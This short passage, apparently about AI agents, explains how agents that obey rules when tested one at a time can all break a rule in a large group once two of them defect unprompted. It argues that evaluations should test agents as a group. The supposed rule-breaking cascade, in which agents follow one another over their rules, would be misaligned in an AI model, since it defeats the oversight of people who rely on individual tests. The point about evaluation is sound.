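Interaction can make a group behave unlike any of its members. For example, each agent in a group might have a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a rule unprompted, but always break it after seeing two others do so. A researcher who tested the agents one at a time would find that they obey 99.9% of the time. In a group of 1,200 that can all see one another, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least two break the rule unprompted, and then all the others follow. A description of each agent's character based on the isolated tests would be accurate but would not predict this. The researcher would have to test the group as a unit, or include in each agent's description how it responds to the others.
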